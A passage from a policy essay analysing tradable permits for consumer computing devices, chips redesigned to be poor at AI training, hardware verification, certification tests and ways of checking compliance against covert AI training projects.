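Companies would also like to bank permits, or save unused ones for later years. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's paper, supports banking for pollutants that build up over time, because the year of release matters little. The timing matters more for devices that last five years. With 80 million permits a year, the stock should settle at 400 million devices. If permits remained valid for one extra year, companies could in the worst case sell six years' worth of devices in five years and push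 the stock to 480 million. A regulator that had set its cap 20% below a danger level of 500 million could just about accept that. With unlimited banking, companies could save permits through ten years of low sales and use them all in a boom. HFC allowances can't be banked, because they expire at the end of the year.

### Imports, used devices and scrap

Importers would need permits on the same terms as domestic manufacturers. The HFC programme requires allowances for gas imported in bulk but not for gas already inside an imported air conditioner. A compute scheme should not copy this gap. If it covered graphics cards but not finished PCs, companies would install the cards in PCs abroad and import the PCs. Travellers could reasonably bring in one or two of their own devices without a permit.

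Exports are harder to handle. If a country joined a scheme to limit its own unverified compute, it would want to refund the permit when a device left, but a covert project might still gather the device abroad. A refund makes sense only when the destination also belongs to the scheme and counts the device under its own cap.

Second-hand sales within the scheme wouldn't need a new permit, since the first seller has already handed one in. Used devices brought in from outside would need one, because otherwise dealers could import old gaming cards in bulk, and these are often better for training than new laptops.

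A sales cap gives people no reason to get rid of old machines. Writing in another context, Bornstein and Bedi describe a remedy called a deposit-refund system, in which buyers pay extra at first and get money back when they return the product. In Michigan, people returned 95% of bottles after one year of such a scheme. If the government repaid $100 of the $250 permit when a licensed recycler destroyed a device's chip, owners would be more likely to hand in devices they no longer use. A covert project that wanted old devices would then have to offer more than $100 for each.

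### Dividing the permits among countries

An international cap would also need a rule for sharing out permits, and different rules would favor very different countries. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), American companies control about 75% of the world's AI compute. If governments divided the 80 million permits by share of compute, the United States would get 60 million. If they divided them by population, it would get about 3.3 million and India about 14 million. India could then sell its spare permits, which would be worth up to $3.5 billion a year.

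Dividing permits among countries by recent device sales would cause the least disruption, but it would keep ownership low in poorer countries just as their people became able to afford computers. A workable compromise might start from sales and move towards population over about a decade. China and the United States would still disagree, because China has about four times as many people.

Free trade in permits between countries would also create a safety problem. A government can reach devices on its own territory more easily than devices abroad, because it can pressure domestic phone companies and seize machines. If one country bought most of the world's permits, its government could gather a dangerous amount of compute even if the world total stayed within the cap. An international scheme should therefore limit how many permits each country can buy from others.

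If governments can't agree on a joint cap, each can still choose its own policy. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that a country acting alone should follow the original rule, using its own costs and benefits. The result assumes that the uncertainties in different countries are independent, which they would not be in a worldwide AI boom.

### Whether trading defeats the purpose

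The usual reason to let companies trade permits is that some can cut back more cheaply than others. *Regulatory Trading*, by the legal scholar David Weisbach, illustrates this with two factories that each emit 100 units of carbon dioxide and must halve their total. If one can cut more cheaply, it might go down to 25 units and sell its spare permits to the other, which emits 75. The climate benefits just as much as if each had cut to 50, and the cost is lower. The government doesn't need to know which factory has the lower costs.

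Weisbach lists five conditions for trading to work well. The harmful substance should mix evenly, regulators should be able to measure it, the cost of cutting it should vary widely, the market should have many buyers and sellers, and there should be no serious moral objection or market failure. Consumer compute meets most of these conditions fairly well. It clearly fails the even-mixing condition, because devices that are harmless when spread across millions of households become dangerous when one organisation owns them.

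Environmental lawyers call this a hot spot. Weisbach's closest example is mercury, since its danger rises rapidly with exposure. If trading lets one power plant emit more mercury while another emits less, the total stays the same, but people near the first plant may suffer more than people near the second benefit. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* similarly concludes, in more general terms, that fixed allocations can do better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. This applies to compute because a PC in a bedroom is a poor substitute for one in a covert data centre.

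An overall cap does little about this. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 100,000 H100s for 100 days. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 H100e on paper, but only half that when training requires 32-bit running totals. The run would then take roughly 475,000 of these cards in one place, before any losses from networking them. That is only 0.6% of 80 million devices. The cards would cost about $950 million at the launch price, and permits at 25 cents per point would add $800 million. A government that wanted a secret AI system badly enough would pay that, and gamers would go without the cards instead.

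Trading permits doesn't always create hot spots. When the United States began trading permits for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, analysts feared that pollution from the Midwest would concentrate in parts of the East. Weisbach reports that this didn't happen, because the most worrying plants were old and cheap to replace. Trading compute permits is more likely to create hot spots, because the most dangerous buyer is likely to be among those willing to pay most.

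Regulators need a rule on how much compute one buyer can gather, even if they ban permit trading. If manufacturers hold the permits, trading only affects whether Lenovo or Dell sells a laptop, and buyers still get it through the ordinary retail market. A tax has the same weakness, because a student and a covert project would pay the same amount per device.

Weisbach describes three ways to control hot spots, and each has a counterpart for compute permits. Regulators could divide the market into zones, with separate permits for households and organisations. They could refuse any trade that would take one holder above a set level. They could also use trading ratios, which require some buyers to hand in several permits where others hand in one.

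A trading ratio is the most interesting of these for compute. Suppose anyone who bought more than a certain number of gaming cards had to pay for ten times as many permits for each extra card. An RTX 5090 would then cost a bulk buyer $1,999 plus $16,760 for permits, or about $45,000 per H100e at its paper rating of 0.42. That is slightly more than the price of an H100, so a company that could legally buy AI chips would have no reason to buy gaming cards in bulk instead. A state that couldn't get AI chips might still pay that much for gaming cards.

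A flat limit on purchases would be simpler. American pharmacies already require identification and limit each customer to a few grams a month of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals turn into methamphetamine. Methamphetamine producers responded by paying groups of people to go from shop to shop, each staying under the limit. A covert project could do the same, but to collect 475,000 cards at two per person it would need about 240,000 helpers, and at least one of them would probably reveal the project.

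Companies and schools often have good reasons to buy hundreds of computers. The best way to let them exceed a flat limit is probably a licence for bulk buyers. MIRI's draft limit for an unregistered cluster, 16 H100e, could also serve as a yearly purchase limit, above which a buyer would have to register and report where the machines are. Based on rated performance, this would allow 38 RTX 5090s or about 325 gaming laptops. If ordinary office laptops didn't count, few businesses would reach the limit.

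Bulk licences would deal with the more practical route to a large covert run, in which someone buys gaming cards and puts them in one building, and would spare nearly all consumers. They would not stop someone from using machines that households already own, perhaps through a hidden software update. That route depends only on the total number of capable devices, so a cap would still have a purpose, though a narrower one. Governments should introduce bulk licences first and add a cap only if home computers linked over the internet become a realistic way to train a dangerous model.

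### Permit proposals for AI companies

Two proposals from 2026 would also ration compute with tradable permits, but both apply to AI companies, not to people who own computers.

Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum, proposes capping the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in each period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Independent evaluators would assess the risk of each developer's work, and a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules, and some of the auction revenue would pay for auditors in countries with few of their own. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split a large run into pieces to stay below the threshold.

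The risk weighting is the part most relevant to consumer hardware. A regulator can't question every laptop buyer about safety, but it can charge more for the riskiest purchases. Charging by TPP, or charging bulk buyers more, is a cruder form of risk weighting.

Bornstein and Bedi have different aims. They want AI companies to use less energy and smaller companies to have a better chance of competing. Their scheme would cover inference and leave training alone, because they think a cap on training would hurt research. Each company would receive free allowances according to

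A = O × B × C,

where O is the amount of computing it does, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an adjustment that the government can use to reward clean energy or penalise past violations. Efficient companies would have allowances left over to sell or bank.

This formula is hardly a cap, because a company that doubled its computing would eventually receive twice as many allowances. It limits power per operation but lets total compute grow, which would defeat the purpose for a regulator worried about that total.

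Bornstein and Bedi also offer a mathematical proof that their scheme reduces computing. They assume that each operation costs a company a, and that better performance brings diminishing returns, whose strength depends on a number k. Without the scheme, the company does

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

operations. With permits at a price of b, each operation costs a + b, so the company does

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

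For k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, computing falls from 10 units to about 3. The algebra is correct, but it shows only that companies do less computing when it costs more, and a tax of b would have the same effect. The model assumes a permit price, and the number of free allowances in it doesn't affect how much computing a company does. But if the government issued too many permits, as the EU did with carbon, the price would fall towards zero and so would the reduction in computing.

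*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax instead, in the form of a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. Its main purpose is to protect government revenue as machines replace workers. Someone who ran an open-weight model on a home computer would buy no AI service and so pay no tax. A high token tax would therefore give people a reason to buy more powerful computers, the opposite of a consumer cap's purpose.

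### Plan A's permits for robots and compute

Plan A has a much larger permit scheme than the one it suggests for consumer hardware. Its governments let the production of AI compute and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States caps robots at 80 million and also caps AI chips, and demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Inspectors already monitor the industry covered, so these permits are meant only to slow growth.

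One reason to slow growth is to preserve the balance of power. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows 150% a year while China's grows 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. Limits on robots would also make it harder for a country to rebuild chip factories quickly if the deal collapsed.

According to Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, governments auction these permits. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes the scenario as giving the "majority of compute and robot permit fees" to American adults through the citizen's dividend, starting at $45,000 each in 2032. For about 270 million adults, the dividend would total about $12 trillion a year. Permit revenue could at least be of that size, since 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each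 would bring in $16 trillion if the government sold them all in one year.

Consumer permits would raise very little by comparison. If all 80 million devices in the hypothetical market were sold in the US, the $20 billion in permit revenue would be enough to pay each American adult about $74 a year. Those payments could offset part of the higher price of a laptop. The revenue could instead fund factory inspections and research into chips that can't train large models.

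## Exempting chips that cannot train large models

If that research succeeds, governments may not need consumer permits for long, because Plan A would not limit consumer chips redesigned to be of little use for training large models ("exempt chips").

In the invented market with 80 million permits, an ordinary device costs $1,000 to make and its permit costs $250. Suppose a device with an exempt chip costs $20 more to make, and buyers value the features it lacks at $50. Buyers would choose the exempt device whenever a permit cost more than the combined $70. The permit price would therefore fall from $250 to $70, and total sales would recover from 80 million to about 93 million. If the redesign became cheap enough and users stopped missing the features, permits would be worth nothing.

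Under the cap, 80 million of the 93 million devices would still have ordinary chips, because manufacturers would keep using their permits. A $250 tax on ordinary chips would make every buyer switch to devices with exempt chips. A government that wants manufacturers to convert all their products should therefore use a tax, or issue fewer permits as exempt chips become available.

### What designers could take away

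The table compares the main options. Most of them only slow training down.

| Design | Effect on training | Effect on running models | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker matrix arithmetic | Large | Small for one user | Mild versions on sale |
| Less memory | Moderate | Large | On sale |
| Lower memory bandwidth | Moderate | Large | On sale |
| Restricted links between machines | Large in one building, none over home broadband | None on a single device | Milder versions on sale |
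| Firmware that slows certain workloads | Large, if it recognises training | None | Tried on cryptocurrency mining and defeated |
| Secure hardware with built-in rules | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Parts are in phones, but nobody has built the whole system |

Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers), and modern graphics chips have special circuits for this. Without those circuits, an RTX 5090 would perform about 105 trillion operations a second instead of 838 trillion, and would count as 0.05 H100e instead of 0.42.

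This would hardly affect someone chatting with a model at home. A model like Qwen3.8-27B performs about two operations for each of its 28 billion parameters to write one token. At 30 tokens a second, that is 1.7 trillion operations a second, which the weakened card could easily manage. Reading takes more arithmetic, because the card processes many tokens at once. A document of 10,000 tokens needs 560 trillion operations, so the minimum reading time would rise from under a second to about five seconds.

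Gamers would lose more, because Nvidia's DLSS feature draws each frame at low resolution and fills in the detail with a small AI model that runs on the matrix circuits. Still, manufacturers already weaken gaming cards in ways that gamers don't notice. Nvidia halves the speed of some training arithmetic on its gaming cards and makes them very slow at 64-bit calculations, which many scientific simulations need but games don't.

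Cutting the memory on consumer chips would hurt ordinary users more than covert AI projects. A household with an 8-gigabyte card could not load Qwen3.8-27B's 17-gigabyte file, but a covert project could split its model among more cards. Video editors and people who play detailed games would suffer too. The limit might not last, since workshops in China already refit gaming cards with extra memory.

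Lowering memory bandwidth has a similar fault, because it slows running a model more than training one. To generate each token, the chip has to read all the model's weights, so an RTX 5090 can generate at most about 105 tokens a second from a 17-gigabyte file. Halving the bandwidth would halve that limit. Training depends less on bandwidth because the chip uses each weight on many tokens per read.

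Restricted links would barely affect households, because a home PC usually does all its work on one card. Cards that train a model together have to exchange corrections to it. For a model of eight billion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange is 16 gigabytes. That takes a quarter of a second at the 64 gigabytes a second that today's gaming cards can reach, but would take 16 seconds if each card could send only one gigabyte a second. Games mostly send data into the card, so a limit on outgoing data would hardly affect them, though it would slow some video editing.

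rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests something similar for exported AI chips. Manufacturers would sell them in fixed sets, or with bottlenecks that prevent unauthorised training. For gaming cards, a bottleneck would be a good defence against someone who filled a warehouse with them. But home broadband is already more than a hundred times slower than one gigabyte a second, so it would do nothing to stop a project that trained a model on machines in people's homes.

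### Nvidia's mining limiter

The remaining way to weaken a chip is to have its software detect training and slow it down. The nearest precedent is a limiter that Nvidia introduced in 2021 to make its gaming cards less attractive for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners were buying cards that gamers wanted and using them to earn money by making vast numbers of guesses at a puzzle.

In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced for Nvidia that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Miners could buy a separate line of cards with no display outputs. In May, Nvidia added the same limit to newly made cards of three more models and labelled the boxes (NVIDIA, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). Cards people had already bought kept their full speed.

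By early 2022, nearly all the current-generation desktop gaming cards Nvidia shipped had the limiter, according to the company's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. It is hard to tell how much this helped gamers, because Nvidia said in the same document that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. Sales of the special mining cards were $550 million that fiscal year, compared with $12.5 billion for Nvidia's gaming business, and had fallen to $24 million by the last quarter. Miners may have preferred gaming cards despite the limiter, or they may have been buying fewer cards of either kind.

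Miners tried to defeat the limiter from the start, with varying success. A little over a year after the limiter launched, the mining-software company NiceHash restored full speed, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. Ethereum stopped using this kind of mining in September 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on October 13 that Nvidia's latest driver had dropped the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test in which the new driver raised one card's speed from 75 million to 103 million guesses a second.

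Limiting AI training would be harder than limiting Ethereum mining. Ethereum mining was a single, publicly known calculation, and PC Gamer points out that some other currencies ran at full speed throughout. Training has no fixed form, and engineers keep changing their methods. The group trying to bypass the limiter might also be a government with far more money than NiceHash. Even if the limiter worked perfectly, halving each card's speed would only double the number of cards needed.

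The mining limiter also shows why it matters whether designers restrict a chip through software or by leaving out circuits. Once somebody defeats a software limit, others can use the same method on a million cards with almost no extra effort, whereas nobody can add missing circuits to a finished chip.

### Hardware that proves what it ran

Another approach would leave the chip at full performance and make it report what it does. In one version, a second processor sits beside the main chip in a tamper-resistant case. It monitors the main chip's work and holds a secret cryptographic key that never leaves the case.

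Each month, the second processor could count the training operations and the other chips involved, and report both numbers in a short statement signed with the key. An inspector could check the signature and trust the numbers without seeing the owner's files, conversations or models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the amount of compute used, the arrangement of the chips and their location among the things that hardware could report. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple hope that a developer could also prove, for example, that a model had passed certain safety tests, while keeping sensitive information secret.

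The same processor could also enforce rules. It could block training a model across more than a few machines but let the owner run any model, or it could block both.

Some of the necessary parts are already common. *Keep the Future Human* notes that most modern phones, and some laptops, have hardware that accepts only approved operating systems and protects fingerprints and other private data. But *5 Plan A scenarios*, a discussion of ways to carry out the plan, says that chips with the full set of controls don't exist yet. It might also be hard to stop owners from disabling the controls on hardware in their own homes, and new designs wouldn't affect chips already in use.

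Aarne and Petrie (2025), who studied this kind of hardware in detail in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, would probably leave consumer chips out. They think ordinary restrictions on large-scale use and a ban on stockpiling would be enough. They also doubt that anyone will ever use large numbers of home computers to train a model that is very powerful for its time. The cost of security is another problem. They suggest that adding 5 or 10% to the cost of an AI chip could be acceptable, but 5% of a $40,000 H100 is $2,000, the launch price of an RTX 5090.

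If governments do want to restrict consumer chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest a cheaper approach based on games consoles. Consoles make it difficult to run software that the manufacturer hasn't approved, and most players don't mind. A small tax on chips that can run anything, or on fast networking, would encourage manufacturers to sell more devices like this. Users who needed an unrestricted machine could still pay for one.

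Approved software is the most mature of these options, since billions of phones already rely on it. It would stop a thief or a criminal group from adding machines to a covert project, but not a government that could order a phone company to approve training software and send it out. For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie describe a remedy in which rival blocs each supply a security processor, and the device locks if the two disagree. On phones, that would give Washington and Beijing a veto over each other's software updates, which neither would readily accept.

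### Whether a chip can be unfit for training

The main objection to exempt chips is that AI uses the same arithmetic as many other computing tasks. To turn a character in a video game, a graphics chip multiplies the position of every corner of the character's body by a small matrix, usually four by four. A language model multiplies matrices thousands of numbers across, but each step is still a multiplication and an addition, so any chip that can draw a modern game can also train a model, however slowly. When announcing the mining limiter, Wuebbling mentioned weather simulation and gene sequencing as other uses people had found for gaming cards.

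Consumer devices are also running more AI themselves, so weakening them is becoming more harmful. Access Partnership's *AI beyond data centres* (2025) forecasts a shortage of inference capacity by 2030 equal to 130% of all planned data centres, and argues that phones and PCs should do some of the work. It estimates that running AI on the device can cut power use by up to 90%. That is a best case from a consultancy that advocates using such devices, but losing even a much smaller saving because exempt chips ran AI badly would be a real loss.

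A chip that blocks training but allows inference could still help train a large model, because training now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and then learns from the attempts that worked. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the compute. A covert project could have consumer devices make the attempts and send them as text, over ordinary broadband, to a small group of hidden AI chips that train the model.

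Such a project would be extremely slow on home computers, because a frontier model doesn't fit on one and would have to be split among several houses. Making thousands of attempts at once also takes far more arithmetic than answering one person, so weaker matrix circuits would slow the project down without affecting an ordinary user much.

Supporters of exemption can reply that a chip should qualify if training on it is uneconomic, even if it is possible. The market may already be moving that way, since IAPS forecast that data-centre chips would widen their lead over gaming cards in training large models. The reply is a good one for companies that can choose between the two kinds of chip, but a government that can't buy AI chips might train on gaming cards at any price.

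For that government, the size of the project matters more than the price. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 475,000 RTX 5090s in one place, drawing roughly 270 megawatts. If a redesign made each card ten times worse at training, the run would take 4.75 million cards. They would cost $9.5 billion at the launch price and draw 2.7 gigawatts, about the output of two or three large nuclear reactors, so the project would be very hard to hide. The reply is weaker for training on machines in people's homes, because the owners would pay for the hardware and electricity, and there would be no single large site to detect.

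Nobody appears to have built a consumer chip for this purpose, so both sides are arguing from indirect evidence. Testing a prototype would settle much of the dispute. Its makers could offer skilled engineers a large prize for training the best model on a few hundred copies. If the prototype was still ten times worse than an ordinary card after a year, measured per dollar and per watt, the reply would hold for now. Testers would also have to check whether ordinary owners noticed the difference in games, video editing and local AI. People already rent out idle gaming cards over the internet, so rental prices would provide a continuing check. If exempt cards began to earn nearly as much for AI training as ordinary ones, somebody would have found a way round the design.

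### A certification test

Two American proposals would certify chips according to their security features. The think tank CNAS (2024) recommended that the government, with help from the national standards agency, NIST, define hardware features that would exempt AI chips from new export restrictions. The other proposal, rebuilding.tech, would extend export controls only to chips without a security certificate.

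For consumer chips, it would be better to test what the device can do than to check a list of features, since a listed feature may turn out not to work. Outside laboratories already confirm the performance of some AI chips under the American rules of January 2026. A regulator could have them test a new consumer chip as follows:

1. Specialists try for six months to remove the chip's restrictions. Any restriction they can remove at a realistic cost doesn't count.
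2. The laboratory trains standard models on 64 copies of the device in one building, and again with the connections slowed to the speed of home broadband. It also measures how fast the devices can make attempts for reinforcement learning.
3. It expresses each result as a fraction of what an H100 would achieve, and the device passes if every score is below a limit.
4. After the launch, the laboratory buys more copies in shops and repeats the measurements, in case the manufacturer supplied special samples.

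The limit should depend on how many devices a covert project could gather. If a dangerous run needs R H100s and the project can secretly gather n devices, each device must score less than

T = R / n.

For a run the size of Grok 4's, R is about 100,000. Suppose a project could either secretly buy a million gaming cards and put them in one building, or use 15 million cards in people's homes, which would be 2.5% of the total if today's number doubled. Dividing R by the number of cards gives a limit of 0.1 for the building and about 0.007 for the homes.

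An ordinary RTX 5090 would fail both tests. After the discounts worked out earlier, it would score about 0.21 in a building and 0.012 in a home. Without its matrix circuits, it would pass both tests with scores of about 0.05 and 0.003, roughly half the limit in each case.

That margin might not last long. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecoms agency, reports that the compute needed for image classification has halved every nine months. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell at the same rate, which is slower than most estimates for language models, a twofold margin would disappear in nine months. People keep a card for about five years, and to remain safe for that long it would have to score about a hundredth of the limit when it went on sale, which no useful gaming card could do.

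Exemption works well only if the regulator measures danger against the best legal models, and only while those models keep improving. Under a fixed definition of danger, better algorithms could make a certified chip dangerous after it has been sold. The regulator could refuse to certify new copies of the chip, but Aarne and Petrie think recalling consumer graphics cards would be impractical.

Revising the exemption every year would be reasonable. The American government revised its first limits on AI chip exports, set in October 2022, after about a year. Export Compliance Daily quotes officials as saying that chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI". The new rule added a measure of performance density, so it could cover a less powerful chip that packed enough performance into a small area.

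Manufacturers plan chips years ahead, so the regulator should publish expected limits for the next three or four years and change them early only in an emergency, such as a new training method that doubles the scores of certified chips. The yearly review should also relax limits that have proved too strict.

Borderline devices could have a middle status. The American rules of October 2023 require exporters to notify the government before sending a few high-end gaming chips to certain countries, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* (2023) describes. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) asks for a formal review of these notifications and a right of appeal. It also objects that when one company gets an export licence, rivals with comparable products may have to wait. A certification scheme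 would need similar protections, because a few months' delay could cost a manufacturer much of a new card's sales.

The limits would also have to be the same in every country that makes chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that nothing technical stops such a country from making chips above an agreed limit without the required protections, so governments would have to keep renegotiating the limits. If China certified a card that the United States rejected, American manufacturers would press for a looser test, and a covert project would know to buy that card.

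## Checking compliance

A permit scheme works only if inspectors can confirm that manufacturers handed in a permit for every device they sold. Inspectors could do most of the necessary counting before the devices reach customers. Finding out how owners use the devices is much harder, and mostly impossible for machines in private homes.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) separates checks on where an exported AI chip is, who has it and what it is doing. The table applies the same questions to a gaming card, from factory to scrapyard.

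| Stage | What inspectors can check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Wafers used, working chips made | Good chips reported as faulty |
| Packaging and assembly | Finished chips, memory fitted | Work at an undeclared plant |
| Performance test | TPP, memory, speed of links | Limits that somebody later removes |
| Border | Declared type and quantity | False labels, detours through other countries |
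| Shop | Serial number and permit | Who the card is really for |
| Bulk sale | Buyer, address, stated purpose | Front companies |
| Home | Almost nothing | Nearly all use |
| Resale | Sales through dealers and large websites | Private sales |
| Scrapping | Chips that recyclers destroy | Old machines in cupboards |

### Counting at the factory

Chips start out on wafers, which are discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The factory prints as many copies of a chip as will fit and tests them. The working ones then go for packaging, which means mounting each on a base with electrical contacts. The number of whole chips that fit on a wafer is roughly

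N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A),

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second removes the incomplete chips around the edge. The chip in an RTX 5090 covers about 750 square millimetres, so about 70 fit on a wafer. For a phone chip of 100 square millimetres, the number is about 640.

An inspector who counts wafers can calculate the maximum number of chips a factory could have made. The real number is lower because some chips don't work, and a dishonest factory could overstate how many failed. If 49 of the 70 chips on each wafer worked and the factory reported only 42, it could keep the other seven for a secret buyer. After 70,000 wafers it would have 490,000 chips, enough for the 475,000 gaming cards that a training run the size of Grok 4's would need in one building. To prevent this, inspectors would have to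 watch the tests and check that the factory destroyed the chips that failed.

Suppliers of other parts provide a second count of the cards. Every RTX 5090 carries 16 memory chips, and three companies make nearly all memory of that kind. The 490,000 secret cards would need 7.8 million memory chips that don't appear in any declared product. Nuclear inspectors similarly add up the nuclear material that entered a plant, subtract what left and what is still there, and investigate any gap.

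Chip companies have sometimes had employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this as expensive and open to abuse. A consumer scheme wouldn't need it, because a sales cap depends on the total sold, not where each crate goes.

Inspectors should arrive without much warning. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is negotiating as part of the annual defence bill, lists "periodic" audits as one way to check on exported AI chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that people who can predict a visit will move whatever they want to hide. The New START nuclear treaty dealt with this by allowing the United States and Russia up to 18 short-notice inspections each a year.

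Even an accurate count of chips may not show who they are for. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but not that they were for Huawei. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government reimposed rules meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

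### Testing what the chips can do

Counting wafers doesn't show how powerful each chip is either, because manufacturers can alter finished chips. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that Nvidia made the A800, which it could legally sell to China, by blowing fuses on finished A100 chips. This slowed their links to other chips but left their processing power unchanged. Nvidia has also sold gaming cards in China with part of the processor switched off. Permits that depend on TPP would therefore require someone to measure it.

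The closest precedent is the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule under which the agency began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves, confirming each product's TPP, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link speed. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the buyer or seller, and the agency can disqualify it at any time.

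The laboratory doesn't have to test every chip, but it must choose the sample itself. If a fraction f of the chips in a large shipment break the limits, the chance that a random sample of n chips misses all of them is

(1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the phones in a shipment have chips that are too powerful, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The size of the shipment hardly matters, so 300 phones would be enough for a shipment of ten thousand or ten million. Performance testing is therefore one of the easier parts of a consumer scheme.

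The January rule also caps the total TPP of a product that goes to China at half the total that has gone to American customers. Exporters have to supply the figures, and the agency can check them. A permit scheme would require phone and PC makers to do much the same calculation.

The customer checks are harder to enforce. An exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use and list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) doubt that American officials can audit much of this once the chips are in China, where a buyer can move them or act for someone else. In *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, Mills (2026) reports that the US government approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant.

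### Borders, shops and scrapyards

Customs records, which list what each importer declares, reveal some smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Procurement records showed that Chinese universities and research institutes had also bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. If the shipped chips were priced like those the universities and institutes bought, the shipments and purchases total about 500 chips.

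The true number is far higher. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Kondi's count included about one in a thousand of them, partly because it covered only chips named in the documents and only six months of procurement records. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in China* (Nusca, 2025) reports that American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments. These devices can expose a smuggling route, but they don't measure the total number of smuggled chips.

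Shop tills could check that each device's serial number matched a permit. Phones allow a further check, because mobile networks can read an identity number in each one. Turkey already blocks phones bought abroad unless the owner registers the number and pays a fee. Graphics cards and most PCs never connect to a mobile network, so unregistered ones would keep working.

Bulk sales deserve the closest attention. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly diverted AI chips to China, shows how a bulk buyer can pass the checks. McGuire recounts that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singapore entity. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies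 kept supplying it with Nvidia's chips.

If a consumer scheme limited unlicensed buyers to 38 RTX 5090s a year, every seller would have to consult the same register, or a buyer refused by one wholesaler could go to the next. It is also unclear who should do the checking. Avellar would give much of the work to exporters and outside auditors, because the American export agency has a small budget and outdated technology. McGuire thinks the Megaspeed case shows the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies.

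Resales are hard to track. CNAS (2025) suggested requiring companies to notify the government whenever a controlled AI chip changes hands. For gaming cards, a sensible version would apply only to dealers and large websites, since someone who sells an old card to a friend doesn't increase the total amount of compute.

Scrapping matters only if the scheme limits compute in use or pays for old devices. Recyclers could hand over the destroyed chips, which would stop them from claiming twice for one machine. But United Nations agencies estimate that only about 22% of the world's electronic waste in 2022 was documented as collected and recycled. A regulator who assumed the rest was gone would undercount the devices still available.

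### AI chips and home devices

Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of AI chips, because most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant can supply. Astral Codex Ten explains that auditors would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors in the factories would track new chips.

Smuggling gives a rough test of that figure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, so smugglers had taken about 3% of the world's AI compute (range 1.5% to 8%). Plan A would leave only 1.5% unaccounted for.

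Smuggled chips could still be found. Many are probably in large Chinese data centres that satellites can see, and under Plan A the Chinese government would have to open those to inspectors. But the records are worse than the estimate suggests. When senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, he gave no clear answer. Finding 98.5% of chips looks possible if both governments really cooperate, but optimistic if they don't.

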